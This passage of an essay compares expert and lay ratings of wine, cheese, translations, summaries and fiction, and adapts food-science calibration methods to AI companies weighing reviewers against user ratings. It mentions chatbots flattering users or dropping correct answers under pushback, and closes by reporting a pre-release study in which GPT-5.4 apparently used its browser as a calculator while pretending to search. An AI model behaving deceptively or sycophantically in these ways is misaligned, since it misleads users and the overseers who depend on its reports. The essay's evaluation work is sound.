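For a $10 wine, the equations predict an average rating of 2.23 from untrained tasters and 2.10 from trained ones. For a $100 wine, they predict 2.12 and 2.30. On a 100-point scale, a tenfold rise in price lowers the untrained rating by about four points and raises the trained rating by about seven. The two groups' predicted ratings are equal at $25.70. The difference between the groups was even clearer when Goldstein and colleagues left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines, even though the remaining prices ran only from $6 to $15.

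These effects are small compared with people's individual tastes. Price and training together explained only 0.5% of the variation in ratings. The relationship between price and rating differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but the trained tasters' own preference for expensive wine was significant only at the 10% level, so it is unclear whether they liked expensive wines more or were indifferent to price.

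Price is also a poor substitute for an expert's judgement of quality, since it depends on things like reputation and scarcity. The study doesn't identify which qualities of the expensive wines the trained tasters may have preferred. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether training gives people a new taste or attracts people who already have an unusual one. Either way, people drink wine mostly for enjoyment, so untrained drinkers have little reason to defer to trained ones. The researchers advise untrained drinkers not to expect to enjoy a wine more just because it's expensive or experts admire it.

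Triangle tests by Roman Weil also seem to show that ordinary drinkers don't prefer the "better" wine even when they can taste a difference. One test compared wines from good and bad vintages that differed about tenfold in price. Tasters picked out the odd glass 41% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and those who succeeded were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

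That second result is weaker than it looks. If a share p of tasters can tell the wines apart and everyone else guesses, the success rate is p + (1 − p)/3. A success rate of 41% means that about 12% of all tasters could tell the wines apart and another 29% guessed correctly. Roughly seven in ten of the "successful" tasters therefore couldn't tell the wines apart, and their preferences would split evenly whichever wine the others preferred.

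A later experiment by Weil is more convincing. About half of the tasters picked out the odd glass. A third would have done so by guessing, so about 25% of all tasters, or half of the successful ones, had really noticed a difference. If those people had been able to use a critic's description, about 75% of the successful group would have matched it to the right wine, including lucky guesses by the rest. Only about half did, the same as if they had all guessed. The critics may have described something real, but their descriptions didn't help amateurs identify the wines.

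### Cheese grades and toothpaste

McBride and Hall compared cheese grades with consumer acceptance in 1979 and found the grades a poor guide to what people liked. Their title called the discrepancy "inevitable", which is plausible given how graders traditionally work. One or two trained judges look for recognised defects and deduct points for each according to how strong it is. This catches production mistakes quickly, but a dull cheese and a delicious one can both get full marks if neither has a defect.

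A grader's method may matter as much as their training. In 1993, Lawless and Claassen compared two types of expert milk assessment. They found that descriptive flavour ratings were more likely to correlate with consumers' liking than traditional defect scores were, even though the descriptive panel wasn't trying to predict liking. This is another reason for model reviewers to rate behaviours separately instead of giving an overall mark.

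Researchers in Norway compared expert dairy assessors' quality scores with consumers' opinions of the same cheeses. FoodNavigator's *Focus on consumer tastes, urges study* (2006) reports that consumers' responses to certain cheeses differed notably from what the experts had predicted. The article concludes that consumers should have more influence over quality standards. That follows if a standard is meant to measure enjoyment, but not if it's meant to catch contamination or mislabelling.

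Other comparisons found agreement. *Sensory Evaluation by Experts and Consumers* (2025), a Russian study of semi-hard cheese, found a correlation of 0.89 between expert scores based on a state standard and consumers' liking scores. The experts' scores were less spread out, which makes them more useful for quality control. *Market-oriented methodologies to optimise consumer acceptability of Cheddar-type cheeses* (Bogue, Delahunty and colleagues, 1999) found that consumers most liked a premium cheese described as creamy and mouthcoating, and least liked a reduced-fat one described as rancid and rubbery. Those last two properties sound like faults, and consumers disliked them too, so a liking test would have been enough to reject the cheese.

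An older example comes from *Consumer Product Testing*, an article in the Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists that describes the consumer panels of the consultancy Arthur D. Little. The firm recruited panelists from employees' families and wanted people who could notice differences and explain them. To check whether its toothpaste panel was representative, the firm had it compare two toothpastes and gave the same comparison to a national panel twice as large. The article reports that both panels showed the same preference trends and gave the same reasons, and that the smaller panel's answers were more definite.

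The article gives no figures for the result. Two panels choosing at random between two toothpastes would favour the same one about half the time, so the panels' matching reasons are better evidence of agreement than their matching preference. The smaller panel also had observant consumers, not trained tasters who had learned to ignore their own preferences. The comparison supports using careful users to explain what other users like, but it's much weaker evidence that professional reviewers share users' tastes.

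The article then argues that a product acceptable to people who can discriminate should also be acceptable to people who can't. Olive oil is a counterexample, because the experts approved of the bitter oils and most Californian consumers didn't. The article's own coffee example also casts doubt on the claim. In a test of a new instant coffee, people who drank brewed coffee recognised the merits of its flavour, but people who drank only instant had become used to insipid coffee. A discriminating panel of brewed-coffee drinkers could have approved a product that its main buyers found strange.

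### Telling a fault from a convention

Experts can agree perfectly about a convention, so their agreement doesn't show that they have found a fault. Olive oil tasters learn in the same training that rancidity is bad and bitterness is good, and they may be equally consistent about both. A property is a fault if there is a reason to object to it that doesn't depend on whether the taster enjoys it, such as that it contradicts the label or signals spoilage. If experts object only because of what they have learned to like, they are applying a convention.

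The same property can be a fault in one product and not in another. Judges of milk learn to recognise rancidity partly by its resemblance to the smell of feta, which is perfectly acceptable in feta itself. Treating a property as a fault can also become a convention once the original reason disappears. In 1934 American judges listed a cooked taste among the undesirable flavours in milk and attributed it to improper pasteurisation. Now that pasteurisation is widespread, judges are much more lenient about the taste, probably because it is familiar and rarely indicates a mistake.

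Olive oil judges shouldn't necessarily become more lenient about rancidity just because Californians have got used to it. Familiarity can explain why people like rancid oil, but the oil has still oxidised.

A company can apply the same reasoning to its reviewers by asking whether an objection would still stand if every user enjoyed the behaviour. If a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, the objection stands because the user leaves with a wrong answer. The company should let users decide about exclamation marks if the reviewer is only tired of seeing them. An objection to a very warm tone may be a matter of taste, or the reviewer may think the warmth makes people attached to the chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues found with their friendship-seeking models.

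Experts can invent respectable reasons for their tastes, so the company should also check those reasons. A laboratory can measure how far an oil has oxidised without anyone tasting it. Similarly, if a reviewer says that a model's chatty style hides mistakes, the company can give people chatty and plain answers containing the same mistakes and count how many they find in each. If people find just as many in the chatty answers, the reviewer may just dislike chattiness.

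## Where expert and lay judges of text disagreed

Unlike people who taste an oil, people who rate a text can skip most of it. So when lay and expert judges of text disagree, the lay judges may have missed what the experts saw, or been rating something else, rather than having different taste.

### News summaries

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries written by 16 summarisation systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) followed the same instructions. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero.

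One summary described a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since its facts were right. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The experts gave a faultless summary of the same story 5.0 on everything, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.4 to 3.8.

The experts' agreement with one another is weak evidence that they were right. At first they agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 compared with 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then rechecked the scores they differed on most, and could see their colleagues' scores while doing it. Agreement rose to 0.71, partly because they corrected mistakes and perhaps partly because they conformed.

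In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an AI model score the same summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, its scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A company could have reported that this automated judge matched human opinion fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which group's scores it used for comparison.

The crowdworkers agreed with each other more than they would have by clicking at random. One crowdworker's scores correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their scores were no use for comparing the systems. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, depending on the criterion, but about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation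 in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

The crowdworkers favoured none of the systems, even though the systems differed a great deal. The experts' average score for coherence was 2.3 for one system and 4.2 for another. If the crowdworkers had merely liked a different kind of summary, they should have favoured different systems from the experts, just as many Californians favoured different olive oils from the experts. The crowdworkers may therefore have failed to measure quality, rather than having their own idea of it. They may have been responding partly to the news story, which was the same for all 16 summaries of an article.

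The article can't be the whole explanation, though. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the crowd's average ratings at about 0.83, so another five crowdworkers should reproduce about 83% of the variation. Article and system together account for around 15%, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation shared among crowdworkers but unexplained. A clerical error that attached crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article could produce a similar pattern, but there is no direct evidence of one.

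In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found that the crowd's scores for any two of the four criteria tended to rise and fall together, while the experts separated fluency and consistency from coherence and relevance. The crowdworkers may have formed an overall impression of each summary and used it to score every criterion. Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' overall scores, so any overall impression the crowd had differed from the experts'.

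Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers are poor raters. Fabbri and colleagues had screened them and paid them about $12 an hour, and the experts got a second round that the crowd didn't. The reanalysis also doesn't prove that the experts were right. But the crowd's ratings didn't distinguish between the systems, which is enough to make them unhelpful for choosing one. An AI company can check its own user ratings by including a deliberately worsened version of its model. If users don't score that version lower than the others, the company can't rely on their scores to choose between candidates.

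### Translations

Disagreements between expert and lay judges are easier to settle in translation, because a professional can often point to the words that are wrong. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined results this way from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest between translation systems.

Professional translators reviewed the outputs of leading translation systems, mixed with human translations, and highlighted every error, up to five per segment. They labelled each error with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error added five points to the segment's score, a minor error added one, and a minor punctuation error added 0.1, so lower scores were better. A segment with one serious mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1. A segment too garbled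 to mark scored 25.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rate the same translations from 0 to 6. The table gives the resulting ranks for some of the ten English-to-German translations.

| Translation | Original WMT ranking | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
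| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two columns for the 0–6 scale are the fairest comparison between lay and professional raters, because both groups used the same scale. Their rankings are fairly similar, but the lay raters barely distinguished between the ten translations. Their average scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide.

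The crowd may have missed how accurate Human P was. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check. The professionals could see that the paraphrase was accurate and ranked it above every machine translation. They also had to mark specific errors, which made it harder to penalise a translation just for being unusual.

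The original WMT ranking shouldn't be taken as the public's opinion. For English to German, the raters were researchers and translators. For Chinese to English, they were crowdworkers, who compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original. The crowdworkers rated only one human translation and ranked it last out of nine. The professionals who marked errors ranked it second out of ten, and moved a system called DiDi from second to ninth. Even careful crowdworkers were at a disadvantage, because a good translation may differ from the reference and they couldn't check it against the Chinese.

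#### How much is just time

A later experiment suggests that haste can matter more than a lack of credentials. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups mark errors in English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. One group was made up of 13 professional translators. The other was made up of in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but didn't need a degree or experience in translation.

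| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2 minutes 28 seconds | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6 minutes 19 seconds | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators used almost the same procedure as WMT's raters, yet they closed about two-thirds of the gap between those raters and the professionals. Nobody varied time alone, and the in-house evaluators also had better examples of errors to learn from, so the extra time may not explain all of the difference. The professionals had a more detailed form to fill in, which probably accounts for some of their six minutes.

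Marking more errors doesn't prove that the errors are real, but WMT's raters seem to have missed errors rather than applied a different standard. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters marked, while WMT's raters marked only 21% of those the professionals marked. The two slower groups are harder to rank. The professionals marked 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators marked, and the in-house evaluators marked 52% of those the professionals marked. Even careful readers miss many errors or disagree about what counts as one.

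Popov and colleagues point out that organisers often call their raters "experts" without giving their qualifications. A model designer who chats with a candidate model for ten minutes before a meeting may be reading like a crowdworker, despite being an expert.

Even with slower reading, neither translation scored higher on both accuracy and fluency. The professionals gave the best machine translation 83.7 out of 100 for accuracy and the human translation 80.8. For fluency, the human translation scored 87.1 and the machine translation 84.1. If the two qualities count equally, both translations average about 83.9. More expertise in Russian can't decide which quality should count more, because that depends on whether the reader needs a contract or a novel translated.

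#### Current practice

Translation researchers are now adopting a method that still uses professionals and error marking but is meant to be quicker. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues showed professional translators several translations of the same document side by side. The translators marked major and minor errors, then scored each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of five, using written descriptions of what each range of scores meant. WMT (2026) announced that it would collect this year's human ratings this way.

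Clearer guidance helped even professional translators score more consistently. When they saw one translation at a time, the new descriptions, tutorial and stepped scale reduced the average difference between two people's scores from 15.9 points to 13.4. In a larger trial, showing three translations together instead of one reduced the difference from 20.0 points to 17.0, and the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54.

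However, the translators who saw three at once also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment against 1.9. Better agreement is valuable, but raters can agree because they all missed the same errors. The new method also takes under a minute per segment, which is closer to the pace Popov and colleagues criticised than to the one they recommend.

### Literary prose

A mistranslation is wrong whether or not the reader minds. Much of the quality of fiction can't be judged independently of readers' reactions, so disagreements about it are more likely to be about taste.

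For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and compared their work with that of three AI models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). The writers and models were given the same instructions and 20 sample passages from each of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and wrote passages of up to 450 words in those authors' styles. Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style.

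The trained readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited online. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

| Readers and question | Ordinary AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
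|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Lay, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Lay, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI, but these ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were because each one divides the odds of a reader picking the AI passage by the odds of a reader picking the human passage. If 74% pick the AI, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the human passage's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, which gives a ratio of roughly 8. The shares in the table reverse this calculation by dividing the square root of the odds ratio by one plus that square root. The odds ratio of 16.65 therefore means that four in five lay readers chose the AI, whereas simple odds of 16.65 would mean about sixteen in seventeen did.

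With the ordinary models, trained readers judged the human writers' passages better written almost three-quarters of the time, while lay readers favored the AI's by a modest majority. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages, lay readers by a wider margin.

The prose had changed between the rounds, though the trained readers' standards probably hadn't. An AI-detection program recognised 97% of the ordinary AI passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained readers liked the ordinary passages less the more machine-like the program rated them. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning, so most of the trained readers' dislike remains unexplained.

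The writers had a financial interest in human prose winning, but in a blind test they chose the machine's prose once it was good enough. This counts against the suspicion that they were defending their profession. It also shows that an expert objection can be specific enough to act on. A company that had dismissed the trained readers as snobs after the first round would have missed an improvement that lay readers liked even more than the trained readers did.

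But the first round gives no good reason to overrule the lay readers about what they enjoyed. They had the same choice between the same passages as the trained readers. They agreed with one another very little about quality (an agreement score of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers), which could mean that their tastes varied or that many read carelessly. The trained readers' higher agreement may just reflect conventions they learned on similar courses.

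### Medical advice

Medical advice is closer to translation than to fiction, because it can be wrong even when the reader likes it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about calf pain that began after a long flight. The chatbot says it is probably a strained muscle and recommends rest. The user finds the answer clear and kind, and gives it a thumbs up. A physician reading the same conversation objects, because the pain could come from a blood clot and the chatbot didn't ask about swelling or suggest seeing a doctor.

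A user's thumbs up on a medical answer is good evidence that the answer was pleasant and easy to follow, but almost no evidence that it was safe, even though the user may have read every word. A company could check whether users' ratings reflect safety by having physicians sort answers into safe and unsafe groups, then comparing the users' average ratings for each group. If the averages are about the same, a high rating is no reason to dismiss a physician's objection.

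However, the physicians' verdicts would be evidence only about medicine. The physicians would have no special authority to contradict users who found a safe answer cold or impossible to understand.

### Which causes favour the experts

The best reason to give experts more weight is that they know things lay judges don't. Someone who can't read Chinese can't tell that a fluent English translation has reversed the meaning of the original, and someone without medical training may not know that a reassuring answer describes the wrong disease. Giving lay judges more time wouldn't help much, and neither would adding more of them, because people who lack the same fact will make the same mistake. But the extra weight should cover only what the expert knows, so a physician's objection to a chatbot's dosage advice deserves more deference than a physician's objection to its jokes.

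Inattention is a good reason to discount a rating, but not to prefer people with credentials. Popov and colleagues' in-house evaluators weren't professional translators, yet they found five times as many errors as WMT's raters. Users who press thumbs up after skimming an answer are much like a rater who spends 34 seconds on a paragraph. Before concluding that users don't mind a fault, a company can pay some of them to read slowly and mark anything they object to. If they find what the reviewers found, the reviewers were right about the fault and the quick ratings were misleading.

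When experts and lay raters disagree because they were given different instructions, the disagreement is not a reason to prefer either group. A rater asked whether a translation preserves the meaning will rank systems differently from one asked whether it reads well, and both can be right. The crowdworkers' near-identical scores for four different criteria suggest that identical instructions may not be enough to make both groups judge the same thing. The remedy is to give both groups the same examples and procedure, including any second round, and measure the remaining disagreement.

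The effect of pay is hard to isolate because the trained raters in these studies were also paid more. Popov and colleagues paid the professionals twice as much per hour as the in-house evaluators. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten judgements of quality, and lay readers about $15 an hour. Better pay may make raters more attentive or attract more capable people, but none of these experiments varied pay alone. In any case, a company should give more weight to ratings from careful or knowledgeable raters, whatever they were paid.

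As with wine, experts' taste deserves no extra weight when the product is for other people to enjoy. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that subjective criteria may have no single correct rating, much as Lin and colleagues argued about business proposals. They were writing about software ratings, such as how readable code is, and the argument is at least as strong for a short story or a chatbot's manner.

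A disagreement often has several of these causes at once, but a company can separate some of them by showing lay raters the exact passages that experts marked. If reviewers say that a candidate model hides uncertainty, but users rated its answers highly, the company could highlight 50 such passages, explain what the model left out, and ask the users to rate the answers again. If their ratings fall sharply, they had missed the problem or lacked the knowledge to recognize it, and the reviewers' judgement deserves more weight than the users' original scores. If the users understand the objection and still like the answers, the reviewers need a reason to overrule them that doesn't rest on users' view of quality, such as a written rule or evidence of harm.

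The explanation has to be neutral, since people may lower a score just because an expert seems to want them to. The company can check for this by also highlighting some harmless passages and criticising them in the same tone. If ratings of those passages fall just as far, the users were deferring to the experts rather than agreeing with them.

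## Linking reviewers' concerns to what happens to users

A company can learn whether users mind a fault by pointing it out to them, but not how much of it they will tolerate. If reviewers rate a chatbot's unearned praise at 3 out of 10, the company still has to find out whether a 3 affects users, and whether a 6 would. Calibration means finding out what a reviewer's score or warning implies about later effects on users.

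Food companies have this problem when they set a shelf life, because a food like yogurt gets worse gradually and has no obvious last good day. ASTM lists changes that a company could treat as the end of shelf life: the aged product is perceptibly different from the fresh one, a particular property has changed, or consumers like it less by a set amount. Ares and Varela argue that once a trained panel has found a difference, the key question is whether it is relevant to consumers.

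### Finding the cut-off

Hough (2010), in *Sensory Shelf Life Estimation of Food Products*, describes a method for answering that question. Researchers choose the property most likely to put people off and prepare samples with increasing amounts of it. A trained panel scores the property's strength in each sample, and consumers rate how much they like the same samples. The researchers then relate the two sets of scores to find the cut-off, the panel score at which liking has fallen too far.

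Suppose a panel scores the staleness of five biscuits from 0 to 100, and 50 consumers rate the same biscuits on the nine-point liking scale.

| Panel's staleness score | Consumers' average liking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 3.9 |

The best-fitting straight line is liking = 7.0 − 0.04 × staleness. If the manufacturer wants average liking to stay at 6.0 or above, the cut-off is a staleness score of (7.0 − 6.0) ÷ 0.04 = 25.

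The manufacturer chose 6.0 itself. Hough also allows a company to calculate the cut-off, usually from the smallest statistically significant fall in liking. If the consumers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that fall is 1.645 × 1.5 × √(2/50), or about 0.49 points, and the cut-off drops to 12. With 200 consumers instead of 50, it would drop to 6. The limit would become stricter because a bigger study can detect a smaller fall in liking, even though the biscuits and people's tastes would be the same.

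This may be partly why such cut-offs can be too strict in practice. *Sensory cut-off point obtained from survival analysis statistics* (Garitta, Langohr and colleagues, 2015) compared an older method based on regression (fitting a line, as above) with one based on what consumers would refuse. For acidity in yogurt and the appearance of broccoli, the regression cut-offs were unrealistically low and would have led companies to reject food that people would have accepted. For a strawberry drink, the two methods gave similar results.

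An AI company could mistake a statistically significant difference for an important one. With a million ratings, it could detect that users like a slightly wordier model less, even if the difference is too small to affect how anyone uses it.

### Measuring refusal

People may still consume a food they like less. Someone might give a slightly dark milk powder a lower score and still drink it, for example. Food researchers therefore often ask a more direct question, such as "Would you consume the sample?" Hough points out that consumers find this easy to answer and that it is close to their everyday choice to eat a food or leave it.

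The researchers then estimate how long a food lasts before people refuse it. They use survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Suppose a consumer accepts yogurts that are 0, 14 and 28 days old but rejects one that is 42 days old. Their limit is somewhere between 28 and 42 days, but the study can't show exactly where. If they accept every sample, including one stored for 84 days, the study can show only that their limit is higher than 84 days. Survival analysis can use these incomplete answers without assuming an exact limit for each person.

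Langohr, Gómez and Hough (2013) replaced storage time with a trained panel's scores in *Quantile estimation of the rejection distribution of food products integrating assessor values*. Thirteen assessors rated the acidity of six yogurts from 0 to 100, three times each. Then 74 consumers tasted the yogurts in random order and said whether they would normally eat each one. Twenty-five consumers accepted every yogurt up to the one the panel scored at 62.7 and refused the next, which scored 85.8.

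The researchers fitted several curves to these answers. One was a Weibull curve, in which the share of people who reject a yogurt with acidity t is 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k). The values that best fitted the answers were λ = 65.1 and k = 4.11, which give these limits:

| Share of consumers who would reject the yogurt | Acidity score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.7 | 32.2 to 44.2 |
| 25% | 48.1 | 43.0 to 53.8 |
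| 50% | 59.6 | 55.1 to 64.5 |

The statistics don't determine which row to use. In *Survival analysis applied to the sensory shelf life of yoghurts*, Curia, Aguerrido and Langohr set the limit at 25% rejection, which gave Argentine yogurts a shelf life of 28 to 41 days. *A Sensory Shelf-Life Study for the Evaluation of New Eco-Sustainable Packaging* describes 50% as the usual limit and uses it to give croissants a shelf life of 109 days in a compostable film and 185 in a biodegradable one. At a 50% limit, half of the customers would refuse the product on its last day, which seems generous to the manufacturer.

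The consumers were also less consistent than the smooth curve suggests. Twenty of the 74 in the acidity study contradicted themselves, for example by refusing one yogurt and accepting a more acidic one. The analysis gives these consumers a wider interval, so their answers count for less.

The main practical benefit is that once a manufacturer knows the acidity limit, it can change the recipe and ask its trained panel to check the result, without running another consumer study. Hough, Calle Rosingana and colleagues (2007), in *Number of consumers necessary for shelf life estimations based on survival analysis*, estimated that such a study needs about 120 consumers under typical assumptions. The manufacturer should use the panel's average, because one assessor's repeated scores for the same yogurt had a standard deviation of up to 23 points, while the standard error of the panel's average was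 never more than 4.4.

### Mapping preferences by group

Using a single cut-off assumes that people mostly dislike the same things, and preference mapping shows where their dislikes differ. *Drivers-of-Liking (DOL) for Boiled Milk among Women of Reproductive Age and Children*, a study from Ghana, describes the usual steps. A trained panel rates the products on many properties, and a statistical method condenses those ratings into a map that places similar products close together. The researchers sort consumers into groups with similar likes and dislikes, then overlay each group's liking scores on the map.

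A simple version of the method fits the equation liking = a + b × (horizontal position) + c × (vertical position) for each group. An arrow that goes b units across and c units up points towards the products the group tends to like. If one group's arrow points towards salty products and another's points away from them, the average score for saltiness describes neither group.

*Sensory perception and consumer acceptance of commercial and salt-reduced potato crisps* used a variant that starts from the consumers' scores and adds the panel's ratings afterwards. It found three groups of consumers. Liking rose with saltiness during eating for 23% of them (a correlation of 0.82) and with crispiness for another 46% (0.89). The remaining 31% liked crisps less when they had dark edges (−0.80). A panel's complaint about dark edges would therefore have mattered mainly to this last group.

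Groups can even want opposite things. In *Sensory evaluation and consumer acceptance of naturally and lactic acid bacteria-fermented pastes*, 150 people tasted six pastes made from soybeans or soybeans and maize. One group disliked the naturally fermented pastes and preferred those fermented with added bacteria, while another disliked all the pastes with added bacteria because they were sour. But an equation with three adjustable numbers can fit six products fairly well by chance, so a company should check its map with new products before relying on it.

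An AI company could build a similar map from reviewers' ratings of warmth, length and bluntness across a few dozen model versions. If reviewers called a candidate too blunt, the map would show which users were likely to agree. The company might then offer a choice of personalities instead of stopping the release.

### Accepting and rejecting batches

Food factories use these limits in quality control. ISO guidance describes an "in-out" test, also called accept/reject, in which assessors decide whether a sample is within a written or physical standard. The company can show assessors what deviations look like by deliberately aging or abusing the product to produce minor, moderate and major examples. ISO recommends that experts choose these examples but check them against consumers' opinions.

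In the biscuit example, the limit was a staleness score of 25, and batches that score above it don't go to the shops. Nobody asks the panel whether customers would mind, because the earlier consumer study already measured that. An assessor who can't stand a batch that scores 18 has no grounds for rejecting it.

Borderline batches need more care. If the standard error of the panel's average is 4 points, a batch with a true staleness of 20 has about an 11% chance of scoring above 25. The factory can taste such batches again before throwing them away. It also has to update the limit occasionally and set it separately for different markets. A bitterness limit for olive oil that suited Californians would probably exclude many of the oils Spaniards like best.

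This approach would suit complaints about a chatbot's wordiness, repetition or excessive formatting. The company could have reviewers score a range of answers on these properties, ask users which answers they would accept, and use the results to set a limit for each property. Reviewers would then need only an afternoon to score a later candidate, and "this is too wordy" would mean that a known share of users would reject the answer.

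### Harms that users enjoy

Cut-offs, survival analysis and preference maps calibrate a panel to what consumers like or accept. They can't set a limit for a harm that people don't notice, just as a tasting can't set a safe limit for bacteria that have no taste. If users enjoy the harm, these methods favour more of it. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones. If a company measured flattery instead of staleness in the biscuit example, the line might slope upwards, and the calculation would then give no maximum.

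For these harms, the company has to measure an outcome other than whether users like the model. It could measure errors by giving people questions with known answers and counting how many come away believing something false. For dependence, it could track people's sadness at the end of conversations over several weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did. For regret, it could ask people a month later whether they wished they had ignored the chatbot's advice. OpenAI's published scores for emotional reliance measure the model's answers and don't show what happened to users.

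Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers rate three versions of a model at 2, 5 and 8 for how much unearned praise they give. The company randomly assigns 1,000 volunteers to each version. After a month, 6% of those using the version rated 2 regret a decision they made on its advice, compared with 9% for the version rated 5 and 15% for the version rated 8. In this example, higher reviewer scores predict more regret, which matters even to users who enjoyed the praise.

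Random assignment matters because, if people chose their own version, those who wanted the most praise might also be those with the worst plans. Regret is an imperfect measure, since people can regret good advice that turned out badly, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may not regret it at all. The experiment shows how much regret each extra point of flattery adds, but the company would still have to decide how much is too much.

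### Scoring past warnings

Reviewers often raise concerns without giving a score out of 10, for example by warning that a candidate shouldn't be released. The company can calibrate these warnings too, by logging them and comparing them with what happened after each release.

A hypothetical company has released 100 models and updates, and recorded whether reviewers objected before each release. It later judges that 20 of the releases were bad and 80 were good.

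| | Bad releases | Good releases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewers did not flag | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Reviewers flagged 12 of the 20 bad releases, a hit rate of 60%, and 8 of the 80 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning reviewers were six times as likely to flag a bad release as a good one. The company needs this ratio to weigh a reviewers' warning against a favourable A/B test.

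Counting how often the reviewers were right would be much less useful, because they judged 84 of the 100 releases correctly and someone who never objected would have judged 80 correctly.

The company can't be very sure of any of these rates, because it had only 20 bad releases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78% for the hit rate and from about 5% to 19% for the false-alarm rate. Under the usual approximation, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has a standard error of √(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/8 − 1/80), or 0.38, which gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 12.7 for the ratio itself. The warnings are almost certainly informative, but the company can't tell whether they are fairly weak or strong evidence.

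A real log would be much shorter. At OpenAI's pace of five major GPT-4o updates in a year, a company would take 20 years to reach 100 releases. After two years, it might have made ten releases, two of them bad, and its reviewers might have flagged one of the two. Their hit rate would be 50%, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 90%.

The result also depends on what counts as a flag. If one uneasy reviewer is enough to flag a release, the reviewers might catch 16 of the 20 bad releases but also flag 32 of the 80 good ones, for a likelihood ratio of only 2. The company has to set the rule in advance and record every reviewer's verdict before launch, including "no concerns". Otherwise, once a release has gone wrong, people will remember having had doubts about it.

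The people who classify releases as good or bad shouldn't know which ones the reviewers flagged, because the warning may influence their verdict. They also need to look for harm that users don't report. Suppose two of the eight false alarms were correct warnings about a harm that nobody had measured. The reviewers would then have flagged 14 of 22 bad releases and 6 of 78 good ones, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 6 to 8.3.

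OpenAI has done something similar with automated predictions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave in real use. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. Across several GPT-5 models, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

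They also published their failed forecasts. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 messages, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. On the main statistical score, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. A company should compare its reviewers' predictions with a simple rule in the same way.

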